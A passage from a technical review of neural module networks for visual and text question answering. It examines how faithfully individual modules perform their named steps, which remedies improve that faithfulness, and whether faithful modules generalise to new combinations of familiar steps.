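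Sum-count and Graph-count have the same F1, but Sum-count has higher precision (0.49 against 0.37) and lower recall (0.31 against 0.39). This may be because Sum-count adds up box probabilities. If three boxes cover one dog, it gets the right total when each has a probability of one third. None of them then reaches the 0.5 needed to count as selected, so the dog is scored as missed. Graph-count allows `find` to give all three boxes a high probability.

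The scores are better suited to comparing networks than to comparing modules. In the Layer-count network, `with-relation` scores three times as high as `find`, even though it usually depends on boxes that `find` has selected. When Subramanian and colleagues pooled the boxes from all examples, the order was reversed, with 0.07 for `with-relation` and 0.13 for `find`. This may be because averaging over examples gives a perfect score to an empty output when the annotator also marked nothing, which may happen more often late in a program.

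### Hidden words and labelled boxes

Subramanian and colleagues then made two additions to the Graph-count network. The first hides the words that each module does not attend to, as in the version that found the llamas, so LXMERT computes the module's input from only the remaining words.

Hiding words raised overall F1 from 0.28 to 0.33. Recall rose from 0.39 to 0.51, as one would expect if `find` had been leaving out objects that didn't fit the rest of the sentence. But precision fell from 0.37 to 0.29, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points, the largest loss from any single change to the Graph-count network. Context can help a module as well as mislead it. A module given only the word "bat", for example, has to guess from the picture which kind of bat the sentence means.

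Before training on NLVR2 begins, the second addition teaches `find` and `filter` which boxes to select. It uses GQA questions that ask whether something exists and need only these two modules, such as "Are there any red cars?" The objects in GQA's photographs already have boxes drawn around them, so the researchers could label the detector's boxes automatically. A detector box is a positive example if its IoU with a correct box is above 0.75 and a negative example if it is below 0.25. Boxes in between get no label.

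For each labelled box, the loss is −ln p if the box is positive and −ln(1 − p) if it is negative, where p is the probability the module gives the box. If `filter[red]` gives a red car a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20, and if it gives 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The network also learns from the answers to these questions. It gets no box labels once training on NLVR2 starts, so nothing directly prevents the modules from drifting from what they have learned.

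Pretraining on boxes raised overall F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 and improved all four types of module, without changing accuracy. Together, the two additions raised F1 by 0.19 to 0.47, more than the separate gains of 0.05 and 0.08 combined. Recall reached 0.66, fairly close to the maximum of 0.84 that the detector's boxes allow, but precision was only 0.42. Precision rises to 0.71 if near misses aren't counted as errors, so many of the wrongly selected boxes were in roughly the right place.

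The improvement did not extend to `relocate`, which scored 0.27 with Layer-count and 0.21 in the final network. Pooling the boxes reverses the order, putting the final network ahead. Averaged over module occurrences, the score fell from 0.50 to 0.43, and with near misses forgiven it rose only from 0.30 to 0.31. Besides finding small objects, `relocate` has to determine how two objects are related, and the GQA pretraining provided no labels for that.

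Better recognition could explain part of the gain in F1. A network trained on labelled boxes will probably recognize dogs better, which will raise its score even if `find` still does some of the work of `filter`. Hiding words teaches the network nothing new about what dogs look like, yet it raised the score for `find` from 0.39 to 0.52 after pretraining. That increase is therefore better evidence that modules had been using information that belonged to other steps.

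Subramanian and colleagues tried the additions only with Graph-count, so their results don't show how Layer-count would have performed with labelled boxes and hidden words. If Layer-count had also reached an F1 near 0.47, the restriction on `count` would be unnecessary, and the network might have kept more of its accuracy.

### Common and rare objects

The average combines very different scores for different objects. Subramanian and colleagues interpret the gap between dogs (0.71) and rarer objects such as safety pins (0.05) as a sign that modules are less faithful for rare objects. In one of their examples, even the network with both additions failed to find the safety pin when processing a sentence about unembellished safety pins.

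The scores cover only four objects, which is a weak basis for a general claim about frequency. A rare object may appear in only a few of the 536 annotated examples, so one or two more could change its average a lot. Safety pins are also small, and separating the effect of frequency from that of size would require scores for common small objects and rare large ones. Either way, someone who has checked the network's outputs on pictures of dogs should not assume that they are equally reliable for safety pins.

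### Scores for the text network

Text-NMN must predict its own programs when answering questions. Some versions received no programs in training, while the others received programs for 4,000 training questions, which the researchers had collected with hand-written rules. The researchers measured answer F1 on the whole DROP development set, so the scores are well below the 77.4 that Gupta and colleagues reported in 2019 for questions their modules could handle.

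The other columns give cross-entropy against the annotated spans, where lower is better.

| Version of Text-NMN | Answer F1 | Overall | `find` | `filter` | `relocate` | Minimum and maximum | `find-num`, `find-date` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programs, `extract-answer` available | 63.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| No programs, `extract-answer` removed | 60.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
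| Programs only | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| Programs, without sorting and comparison | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 10.6 |
| Programs and labels for module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 7.6 |

Labels for module outputs had the clearest benefit, lowering cross-entropy from 11.2 to 6.5 while answer F1 rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The 4.7 drop means that in a typical output, the product of the probabilities on the annotated spans became about 110 times as large (e^4.7 ≈ 110). For an output with two spans, that is roughly a tenfold increase per span.

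The labels cover only `find-num` and `find-date`, which link events to numbers and dates, yet `find` and `filter` improved by about as much. The way the modules are connected can explain this. In the notation of Guo, Li and Haffari (2021), in *Improving Numerical Reasoning Skills in the Modular Approach for Complex Question Answering*, slightly simplified, `find-num` gives number j the probability

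T(j) = Σᵢ P(i) · A(i, j)

where P(i) is the probability that the previous module gave word i and A(i, j) is how strongly word i points to number j. Suppose `find[touchdown run]` wrongly puts half its probability on a 49-yard field goal. `find-num` will then put about half of its own probability on 49. If the label lists only the lengths of the touchdown runs, one way to reduce the error is for `find` to move its probability to those runs. A label for one module can therefore correct the module before it.

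Removing `extract-answer` lowered cross-entropy from 9.5 to 6.9 and improved every type of module. But answer F1 fell from 63.5 to 60.8, because the network then had to use its other modules even for questions they cannot express.

Subramanian and colleagues write that removing the sorting and comparison modules made faithfulness significantly worse, at 8.4 (lower is better). The paper does not say which versions it compares. Judging by the table, the comparison must be with the version with output labels, which scored 6.5, because the version trained with programs only scored 11.2. The network without the sorting modules presumably received output labels too. If so, the removal raised the cross-entropy of `find` from 7.6 to 9.6, as expected if `find` had begun to select the longest or shortest event itself, and lowered answer F1 by 1.9 points.

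The version trained with programs only has the worst cross-entropy in the table. Its `filter` module scores 16.9, compared with 9.5 and 7.3 in the versions without programs. Subramanian and colleagues do not discuss this. The networks trained with and without programs may have differed in other ways, so the table doesn't prove that programs do harm. But it doesn't support the idea that showing a network the right steps is enough to make its modules carry them out.

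All the improvements reported for Text-NMN were significant at p < 0.001 in a paired permutation test. For the image network, the researchers tested only the largest difference, between Layer-count and Graph-count with both additions. They reported no test for the smaller differences in between, such as the 0.05 from hiding words.

### Much better faithfulness at a minimal cost

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that their methods yield "much better faithfulness, at a minimal cost to accuracy". Faithfulness did get much better in the image network, where F1 rose from 0.11 to 0.47, a little under half of the way to the ceiling of 0.89. The agreement is still poor in absolute terms. They call the final network "Faithful-NMN", but a person who reads `find[dogs]` and assumes that the network has found the dogs and nothing else will often be wrong.

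The final network's accuracy was 2.5 points lower than Layer-count's and 3.0 points lower than LXMERT's. Whether this loss is minimal depends on the comparison. The share of wrong answers rose from 28.8 per cent with Layer-count to 31.3, an increase of about 9 per cent, and the final network lost about an eighth of Layer-count's 21.2-point advantage over random guessing. With 5,772 test examples, chance could produce a difference of up to about 1.7 points between two networks that err independently, and less between networks that fail on the same sentences. The 2.5-point loss is therefore probably real, but the 0.9-point difference between the pretrained network with and without hidden words may not be.

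The effect on accuracy also depends on the remedy. Box pretraining improved the modules without lowering accuracy, and so did output labels for Text-NMN. Restricting `count`, hiding words and removing `extract-answer` all lowered the answer scores. Some loss is to be expected from these three remedies, because each removes a way the network had been getting answers right.

The remedies have drawbacks besides lost accuracy. Berlot-Attwell, who describes the fidelity of the original modules as poor, points out that they either limit what a module can learn or require more annotation. The image network could use boxes that GQA already had, but for a task without such a dataset, someone would have to draw them.

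The text experiments don't show how much using modules lowers performance, because the table has no model without modules, as LXMERT is for images. Gupta and colleagues made that comparison in their 2021 work on paired examples, using a part of DROP that their modules could handle. MTMSN, which has no modules, scored 72.8 F1 there, and a plain Text-NMN scored 70.3.

### Later scores on the same annotations

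Non-exhaustive searches found no independent replication of these experiments and no later scores on the NLVR2 annotations. The only later scores they found on the DROP annotations are from Gupta and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original experiments. They trained a plain Text-NMN, with gold programs but no labels for module outputs, and a version with an extra training term that rewards consistent outputs across related questions.

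| Network | `find` | `filter` | `find-num`, `find-date` | `relocate` | Minimum and maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, programs only | 13.7 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2020, with output labels | 7.6 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2021, plain | 14.3 | 21.0 | 30.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 2021, with consistency term | 4.4 | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The 2021 paper uses the name `project` for the module listed in the table as `relocate`. Its overall scores, 46.3 for the plain network and 13.0 with the consistency term, can't be compared with the overall scores from 2020. The 46.3 is higher than the average for any type of module, so it can't be an average over module outputs. Gupta and colleagues may have summed the scores of all the modules in a program.

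Scores for individual module types are easier to compare. The plain networks from the two papers score similarly on `find` and similarly poorly on `filter`, so the original finding held up in a second round of training with different data. The two networks' scores for `find-num` and `find-date` differ by more than a factor of two, which may come from the training data or from how the scores were calculated. This difference makes it risky to conclude that the consistency term works better than output labels, although its scores for `find` and `filter` are the lowest in the table.

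Other work on module networks for DROP went back to measuring answers. Guo and colleagues raised F1 from 77.4 to 80.4 on the subset that Gupta and colleagues had used in 2019, partly by giving the number modules access to the question. Their version of `find-num` returns

λT + (1 − λ)T′, with λ = 0.5

where T is the distribution defined above and T′ comes directly from the words of the question. T′ does not depend on the output of `find` at all. Half of what `find-num` returns therefore bypasses the step that the program shows before it, and the answer may be right even if `find` has selected the wrong event. This change alone raised F1 by 1.6 points.

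Chen and colleagues also gave modules access to the question when they added modules for addition and subtraction. On an extended subset that includes arithmetic questions, their network scored 75.2 F1, compared with 57.5 for the original. Most of the gain came from the new modules, since the network still scored 74.3 without access to the question. New modules for missing operations should reduce the extra work `find` has to do, while access to the question could have the opposite effect. Both papers describe module networks as interpretable, but they report only answer scores, which cannot show whether either change made the modules more or less faithful.

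## Whether consistency between questions or fixed operations keep modules to their task

Labels for module outputs improved both of the networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested, but someone has to supply the labels. Two other remedies are meant to work without them. One is to train a network to return the same output for a step that two questions share. The other is to fix most of the operations by hand, so that training affects only how the system recognizes objects and their properties.

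### The same step in two questions

The programs for "who kicked the longest field goal?" and "how many field goals were scored?" both contain `find[field goals]`, which should return every field goal in the passage. In a plain Text-NMN the two outputs can differ, because `find` also receives information about the rest of the question. In their 2021 work on paired examples, Gupta and colleagues add a training term that penalizes the difference. If p and q are the two outputs, each a probability distribution over the words of the passage, the penalty is

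D(p, q) = KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Its value depends on the order of p and q, so the penalty adds the divergences in both orders to treat the two questions alike.

Suppose a passage reports field goals of 49, 35 and 22 yards. For the question about the longest one, `find` puts 0.90 on the 49-yard kick and 0.05 on each of the others. For the counting question, it puts a third on each. The two divergences are 0.704 and 0.934, so the penalty is 1.638. Training can reduce it by spreading out the first distribution, which is the desired result, or by concentrating the second on the 49-yard kick. The penalty is zero if `find` produces the same distribution for both questions, whether that is the first or the second. It doesn't indicate which output is right,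 so that information has to come from the answers.

The term also doesn't need an answer to the second question, so Gupta and colleagues could make up questions to pair with the real ones.

### Three sources of pairs

Some pairs already exist in DROP, which often has several questions about one passage. Gupta and colleagues looked for questions about the same passage that use `find` on phrases with the same meaning, such as "passing touchdowns" and "touchdown passes". They accepted a pair if an automatic similarity score exceeded 0.6 and both phrases mentioned the same people or things. Without the second condition, "Jay Feely's field goal" would have matched "Janikowski's field goal". The search found 7,018 pairs for 6,039 of the 18,299 training questions.

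Templates supplied pairs for 10,882 questions. The main template puts "What were the" in front of the phrase that `find` works on, giving "What were the field goals?" Questions about the longest, the shortest and the number of field goals share this partner, which links them to one another. Another template replaces "longest" with "shortest". For dates, the templates produce questions such as "When did the Battle of Drumclog?", which is ungrammatical but still contains the shared step.

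For the third source, a language model generated questions with numbers and dates from the passage as their intended answers. This produced 2,632 new questions, paired with 2,079 from DROP. Gupta and colleagues left out football reports because the generated questions often treated an event as if it had happened only once. Given a passage with touchdown passes of 3, 14 and 77 yards and the answer 3, the model typically generated "How many yards was the TD pass?"

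The method needs no labels for module outputs, but it does need programs to identify which questions share a step. Every question in this training set had a program.

### Effects on answers and module outputs

All three sources raised answer F1 on the part of DROP that the modules cover. It rose from 70.3 to 71.0 with found pairs, 71.2 with generated pairs and 72.3 with templates. All three together raised it to 73.5, slightly above the 72.8 of MTMSN, the comparison model without modules. Templates helped most, but they also covered the most questions, which may explain their advantage. The network became more accurate as its modules improved, whereas hiding words and restricting `count` had both lowered Visual-NMN's accuracy.

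Overall cross-entropy against the annotated spans fell from 46.3 to 13.0, though neither value is comparable to the 2020 scores. The penalty applies only to `find`, but `filter` and the modules that look up numbers and dates improved by at least as large a factor. They take their input from `find`, directly or through another module, so they probably benefited from its better output.

The score for one module type, `relocate`, worsened from 0.9 to 1.4. If these are averages over outputs with a single gold span, the typical probability on the right words fell from about 0.41 to 0.25. Gupta and colleagues don't discuss the change. They trained each model from two random starting points and kept the run that did better on validation questions, so the difference may come from the particular training run.

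### How many kinds of question it takes

Gupta and colleagues also trained the network on a smaller set of only maximum, minimum and counting questions, and varied which types they paired with template-generated questions.

| Kinds of question with partners | F1, maximum and minimum | F1, counting | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Maximum and minimum | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
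| Maximum and counting | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| All three | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

Pairing only maximum and counting questions barely improved the modules. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to `find` consistently returning only the longest field goal.

This is surprising given which sets of kicks the answers should allow. Suppose `find` must return the same set for every question about the passage with kicks of 49, 35 and 22 yards. Of the seven non-empty sets, four contain the 49-yard kick and so give the right answer for the longest. If the shortest must also be right, the set must be either all three kicks or just the 49-yard and 22-yard ones. If the count must be right instead, only the full set works. With exact later modules, pairing maximum with counting questions should therefore have been enough, and pairing maximum with minimum questions should have left a shortcut, but the measured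 scores have the opposite order.

A likely reason is that counting questions do little to correct `find` in this network. The probabilities that `find` outputs always add up to 1, so `count` can't get the number by adding them and has to infer it from how they are spread. Counting F1 was only 43.0 in this condition, so many wrong counts evidently went uncorrected. A question about the shortest kick is harder to answer correctly when `find` is wrong, because if `find` returns only the 49-yard kick, `find-min-num` has no other kick to choose from.

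The number of constraints matters less than which wrong outputs they exclude and whether later modules turn those outputs into wrong answers. Three kinds of question worked well here, but no fixed number would be enough for every module. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* similarly concludes that if no rule links two groups of symbols, a network can mix up the symbols within each group independently. Even when rules link all the symbols, as they may in modular arithmetic, the network can sometimes shift every symbol round by the same amount without breaking any of them.

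### Operations written by hand

The second remedy removes most of the learned modules. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes NS-VQA, a system for CLEVR's rendered scenes. One neural network turns the image into a table with the shape, size, colour, material and position of each object. Another turns the question into a program, which ordinary Python functions run on the table. `filter[red]` keeps the rows marked red, and `count` returns the number of rows. These functions have no weights and no access to the image.

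NS-VQA answered 99.8 per cent of the questions correctly after training with only 270 gold programs. Its fixed functions can't adapt to a wrong program, so a wrong program is more likely to produce a wrong answer, which training can then correct. With 9,000 gold programs, NS-VQA recovered nearly all the programs in the test, while Johnson and colleagues' network, whose modules are learned, recovered about half. But NS-VQA also needed 4,000 images with every object labelled to train its object network.

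Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, removed those labels. Their system, NS-CL, learns what "red" or "cube" looks like from questions and answers. It represents each detected object i by a vector oᵢ and computes, in slightly simplified form,

Pr(object i is red) = σ((⟨u(oᵢ), v⟩ − γ) / τ)

Here u is a learned function that extracts colour, v is a learned vector for "red", and ⟨ , ⟩ is cosine similarity. The constants γ and τ shift and scale the result, and σ turns it into a probability. The operations are fixed formulas. `Filter` takes the smaller of an object's input probability and its concept probability, `Exist` takes the largest probability in the set, and `Count` adds up the probabilities. With the invented probabilities for the black dog, brown dog, black cat and red sofa, filtering the dogs for black would leave 0.95, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.04. The count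 of black dogs would be 1.08, compared with 2.00 for all dogs.

This design guarantees that the system carries out each step as named. `Count` can't recognize objects, and `Filter` can't pick out the largest one. The image affects the answer only through the objects and their classifications, so the program's steps fully explain how the system gets from those classifications to the answer.

NS-CL also builds in the consistency between questions that the paired penalty only encourages. It uses the same vector for "red" in every question, so an object in a given image has the same probability of being red whatever else the question mentions. The object's surroundings can still affect that probability, because oᵢ includes features of the whole image, which the system needs to determine relative size and position.

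In NS-VQA, the program doesn't account for every answer. If a function receives an input of the wrong type, such as a number instead of a set of objects, the system picks an answer at random. NS-CL stops instead. When a question asks for the colour of "the big metal object" and the scene contains two, NS-CL reports that the question is ambiguous.

Mao and colleagues report that NS-CL classified CLEVR's object properties with about 99 per cent accuracy and answered 98.9 per cent of the questions correctly. With a tenth of the training images it still scored 98.9 per cent, while Mascharka and colleagues' network, which must also learn to count and compare, fell to 54.2 per cent.

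*Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025), a later account of NS-CL, describes it as needing no annotations on images or programs. NS-CL did learn its concepts without such annotations, but its object detector had been trained on 4,000 images with labelled boxes. Berlot-Attwell learned from the researchers that NS-CL's search for programs that give the right answer used only templates taken from gold programs.

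### Correct steps with the wrong concepts

Fixed operations guarantee that `filter[red]` keeps the objects classified as red, but not that those objects are red. For example, in Bortolotti and colleagues' task of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd, a network could classify every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and a fixed rule would still give the right answer.

Yi and colleagues observed a mistake of this kind in NS-VQA when cubes and cylinders swapped colours between training and testing. Accuracy fell from 99.8 to 63.9 per cent because the object network had learned to recognize shape by colour. When they gave the shape recognizer grey-scale images instead, the system reached 98.4 per cent accuracy on the swapped colours without any training on such scenes.

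Exact execution did not prevent the failure here. Mascharka and colleagues' network, which has learned modules, fell only to 75.4 per cent in the same test. Correct labels for every object did not prevent the failure either, because colour was enough to tell a cube from a cylinder in the training scenes. The fixed functions did make the fault easier to locate, because if the program was correct, a wrong answer could only come from an error in the table.

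NS-CL can also reach a right answer through the wrong object. Mao and colleagues show that it answered one question about a photograph correctly after selecting a dish instead of the cake. The displayed steps still describe how the system got its answer, so a reader can see a mistake that the answer alone would have hidden.

The high concept accuracy on CLEVR seems to depend on the questions as much as on the fixed operations. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a model on similar scenes with the correct rules built in, and it did poorly on the concepts, but it was trained only to predict which of three classes an image belonged to. NS-CL was trained on 20 questions per image, and its training began with short questions about scenes of at most three objects. When Mao and colleagues used larger scenes from the start, NS-CL recognized objects at close to chance.

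Spatial relations were harder for NS-CL to learn than colours or shapes. In CLEVR's questions, a `Filter` step always follows `Relate`, as in "what size is the red thing left of the cube?" If the scene contains only one red thing, `Relate` could return every object and the answer would still be right. Mao and colleagues therefore added questions such as "What's the number of objects that are left of the cube?", where `Relate` has to return the right objects. Like the templates of Gupta and colleagues, these questions help by making a wrong intermediate output affect an answer.

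A few labels may also be enough. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) argues that training on answers cannot correct a shortcut a network has already learned, and proposes using one labelled image per digit to establish what each digit looks like. This requires far less labelling than annotating module outputs, though it suits digits better than a relation like "left of", which has no typical appearance.

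*Answering Without Arriving* (2026) examines questions about an agent's route through a house. A symbolic record of rooms, objects and actions gives the right answer to every question, but accuracy was only 57.4 per cent when the evidence was the camera frames cited for each answer. Some objects were only 33 pixels in size, and some sets of frames left out the observation that decided the answer. A derivation from the record can therefore confirm an answer that the cited frames don't support.

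Non-exhaustive searches found no measurements of concept accuracy on compositional questions about photographs for 2025 or 2026 systems with fixed operations. The direct measurements come from digits and rendered scenes, where the correct concepts are known in advance.

### Flexibility and traceability

Berlot-Attwell grants that fixed operations give NS-CL "perfect traceability", meaning that a person can follow every step, but objects that the system can't learn a new kind of step without a programmer. Mao and colleagues had to add two operations to the 13 in its CLEVR language to handle scenes from the game Minecraft. One selects an extreme, such as the closest animal, and the other tests whether an object belongs to a set. They left questions about events and activities to future work.

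One reply is that such additions take little retraining because the learned concepts carry over. Mao and colleagues gave NS-CL a new set of operations for matching captions to images and retrained only the parser. It reached 97.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.9 for a conventional network trained on the task. New concepts need no new operations. After fine-tuning on 100 images with a colour absent from its earlier training, NS-CL answered 93.9 per cent of questions about such images correctly.

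Learned modules and NS-CL's operations both come from a fixed list, so either system can lack an operation that a question needs. The gap is easier to overlook with learned modules, because another module can learn to do the missing work while the program looks complete. NS-CL's `Filter` is less able to compensate, so the gap is more likely to show up as a wrong answer or a failed program.

*Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) extends the approach by obtaining logical rules from language models, which could reduce the programming needed for new questions. *Neuro-Symbolic Decoding of Neural Activity* (2026) extends it to brain scans, using fixed execution and learned concepts. Its concept modules score brain regions by how well they support predicting a concept. These scores are harder to check than the output of `find[dogs]`,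 because an annotator can't mark the correct regions just by looking at the scan.

Berlot-Attwell contrasts NS-CL with the Neural State Machine, which replaces named steps with learned vectors. A reader can only guess what each vector does from the question words it attends to. The Neural State Machine avoids the difficult task of predicting a discrete program, and it had the best results on GQA among the systems in the review. But adding an attribute to it requires changing the architecture, whereas in NS-CL this mostly means extending a list.

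## Whether faithful modules generalise better

A network made of modules should be able to answer questions that combine familiar steps in new ways. If `filter[black]` keeps the black objects from whatever set it receives, it doesn't matter which module produced the set or which one comes next. Modules that perform their intended operations should therefore work in any order a gold program specifies. If a network fails on new combinations even with gold programs, at least one module probably isn't performing its intended operation. Berlot-Attwell raises this doubt about the network of Johnson and colleagues.

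A failure could also have a milder cause, which is that a module performs its operation only on the kinds of input it saw in training. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) discusses networks that had seen the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence and often made errors when it was the object. The paper finds that neural networks represent information compositionally, but suggests that they may do so only for combinations they have encountered. An NMN with this limitation could agree with annotators on familiar programs and still fail on new ones.

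Good generalisation also does not prove that modules are faithful. Suppose `find[dogs]` gives dogs a low value and everything else a high one, and every later module treats low values as selected. The network would answer correctly however the modules were combined, but a person looking at the output of `find[dogs]` would see everything except the dogs highlighted. A network that barely uses its program could also perform well on new programs.

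*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) still treats the idea that modular structure improves generalisation as a hypothesis to test. Several experiments on NMNs are relevant, but most measured only answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about the modules.

### Matching phrases in unfamiliar places

CLEVR questions identify objects by position ("left of the ball") or by a property they share with another object ("the same size as the ball"). Phrases of the second kind, called matching phrases, occur in fewer types of question. In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) wrote seven question templates that put matching phrases where CLEVR has only spatial ones. Their test set has 3,600 questions per template, all about ordinary CLEVR images. For comparison, they also tested each network on the most similar questions that CLEVR allows.

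The table shows percentage accuracy for Johnson and colleagues' network, whose modules exchange tensors, and Bahdanau and colleagues' Vector-NMN, whose modules exchange single vectors. Both networks were trained only on CLEVR and received gold programs at test time.

| New combination | Tensors, similar CLEVR questions | Tensors, CLOSURE | Vectors, similar CLEVR questions | Vectors, CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
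| Spatial phrase inside a matching phrase | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Matching phrase inside a spatial phrase | 98.3 | 79.3 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Comparing a matched object with a simply described one | 99.2 | 90.7 | 99.4 | 98.5 |
| Comparing a matched object with a spatially described one | 98.9 | 91.2 | 98.9 | 98.4 |
| Spatial "and" matching | 99.0 | 64.9 | 98.1 | 86.3 |
| Simple "or" matching | 94.4 | 44.8 | 92.7 | 91.5 |
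| Spatial "or" matching | 93.1 | 47.9 | 89.9 | 88.6 |

The tensor network did worst on "or" questions. One example asks how many things are either cubes or else cylinders of the same size as the red object. The answers to these questions are 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing among them would score 33 per cent, not far below the network's 44.8. Without a step that only checks that there is a single red object, the program is

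`count(union(filter[cube](scene), filter[cylinder](same_size(filter[red](scene)))))`

where `scene` returns all objects and `union` merges two sets. The similar CLEVR question has a spatial relation such as `relate[left]` in place of `same_size`, and the rest of the program is the same. The network also handled `same_size` well in the questions it had trained on. In both programs, `union` should receive a set of cubes and a set of cylinders. If the tensors represented only those sets, `union` would have no way of knowing how the network had found the cylinders.

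This is fairly strong evidence that the tensors carried more than the set of objects a module was meant to receive, or that a module responded to more than that set. It doesn't show which module was at fault.

The inference that faithful modules generalise better depends on the gold programs. When NS-VQA, whose operations are fixed functions, predicted its own programs, it answered 69.5 per cent of the simple "or" questions and 33.3 per cent of the "and" questions correctly. After Bahdanau and colleagues fine-tuned it on 36 new questions per template, with programs, it scored 100 per cent on all seven tests. Its functions were correct throughout, and the earlier errors came from the parser, which failed on the new questions. Vector-NMN scored 64.9 and 32.5 per cent on the same two tests with predicted programs, compared with 91.5 and 86.3 per cent with gold programs.

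### What changed along with the message

A module in Vector-NMN reads the image and outputs 128 numbers, compared with 25,088 in the tensor network. In slightly simplified form, it computes

h = maxpool(F(v; γ, β)), with (γ, β) = G(e, h₁, h₂)

where v is the image features, e is a learned vector for the module's name, and h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the modules before it. The network G turns these three vectors into scales γ and shifts β, which adjust the convolutional layers F. All modules share the weights of F. The last operation, max pooling, keeps the largest value in each channel and discards where in the image it occurred.

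As Berlot-Attwell objects, Vector-NMN differs from the tensor network in other ways, including its shared weights and its modules' access to the image. Berlot-Attwell suggests comparing Vector-NMN with other networks that pass small messages, such as Visual-NMN and those of Mascharka and colleagues.

Bahdanau and colleagues ran two experiments that partly answer the objection. In one, they gave every module of the tensor network access to the image. In the other, they kept Vector-NMN's shared weights and access to the image but left out the pooling, so its modules still exchanged tensors. Both networks did worse on CLOSURE than on similar CLEVR questions. Shared weights and access to the image were therefore not enough to prevent this drop, and Bahdanau and colleagues conclude that pooling is a key cause of the improvement.

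The second network lacked pooling, but it also differed from Vector-NMN in how a module uses an earlier module's output. In Vector-NMN, that output sets the module's scales and shifts, while in the version without pooling it enters alongside the image features. The version without pooling was also less accurate on ordinary CLEVR questions (94.8 per cent, compared with 98.0 for Vector-NMN), so it may have learned the individual operations less well.

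Even if small messages do improve generalisation, that doesn't show that Vector-NMN's modules are faithful. Vector-NMN did best on CLOSURE with gold programs, but its intermediate outputs are very hard to check because a pooled vector has no map of positions that an annotator could compare with the correct objects.

CLOSURE is also a limited test of generalisation. Berlot-Attwell points out that none of its questions refers to more objects or sets of objects than the maximum in CLEVR, so a network could pass CLOSURE and still fail on longer questions.

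### New words in a familiar program

The earlier paper *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) kept the program fixed and changed only the words. It introduced SQOOP, a dataset of small images that each contain five letters or digits. Each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another, as in "Is there a letter A left of a letter B?" With 36 characters and four relations, 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions are possible.

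In the hardest version, each character on the left of a question has only one partner on the right during training. If A's partner is B, the network never trains on a question with A on the left and C on the right. The million training examples cover only 144 of the 5,040 questions, and the network is tested on the other 4,896. Both characters in a question always appear in the image, and each satisfies the relation with some other character there, so a network can't answer by checking only one of them.

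Bahdanau and colleagues built NMNs from three modules, one for each character and one for the relation, and connected them in different ways. In the tree layout, the two character modules work separately and the relation module combines their outputs. In the chain layout, the module for the second character receives the output of the first. They fixed which word each module received. The tree layout solved even the hardest version of the task, and they found that the layout was crucial to this result.

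Two networks without named modules did worse. MAC made errors on 13.7 per cent of the new questions on average and FiLM on 34.7 per cent, although both had error rates below 1 per cent when training covered every pair of characters. Three of MAC's 15 runs generalised well, with error rates around 0.5 per cent, and in those runs one unit focused strongly on the first character's name and another on the second's. A network can evidently learn a useful division of work that isn't built into it, but most of the runs did not learn one.

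The tree probably does better because it keeps the two words apart. In the hardest version, A always predicts B, so a module that receives information about both can learn to recognise the pair instead of the individual characters. In the tree, the module for A receives no information about B. Similarly, reading digits separately removed shortcuts in Marconato and colleagues' experiments.

Bahdanau and colleagues also tried letting the network learn its layout or its attention over words. The network often either failed to learn the tree layout or spread each module's attention over several words, and then generalised poorly in the hardest version. Their results suggest that giving a module only the information it needs helps the network generalise to new combinations. But the researchers did not compare module outputs with the correct characters, so they could not show that the tree's modules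 located A and B.

The SQOOP results also show that large messages are not enough to cause a failure, which complicates the explanation of CLOSURE. One of the trees used Johnson and colleagues' type of module, which exchanges tensors, and generalised almost perfectly. The CLOSURE paper does not explain the discrepancy. One possible explanation is that every SQOOP question has the same program, so the relation module always receives its messages from two character modules, whereas in CLOSURE a module has to work in an arrangement it was never trained in.

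### How finely to divide the modules

D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, studied how much of a network different operations should share. They divided up both the modules and the image encoder, which turns the picture into features before any module runs. They compared the usual NMN design, with one encoder shared by all operations, to designs with a separate encoder for each group of related operations, such as those about colour, or for each operation. All their networks used gold programs.

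One experiment used images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and brightness, with many combinations of these properties withheld from training. Networks with a separate encoder for each group of operations did best on the new combinations, and those with a single encoder for all operations did worst. In some cases, designs differed by about 15 points. Training on ten times as many examples of the same combinations did not help.

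The grouped encoders also helped Vector-NMN when cubes and cylinders swapped colours between training and testing. Accuracy on the swapped scenes rose from 73.2 to 77.3 per cent, and from 40 to 52 per cent on questions asking for an object's shape. Accuracy on scenes like those in training fell from 98.0 to 94.4 per cent.

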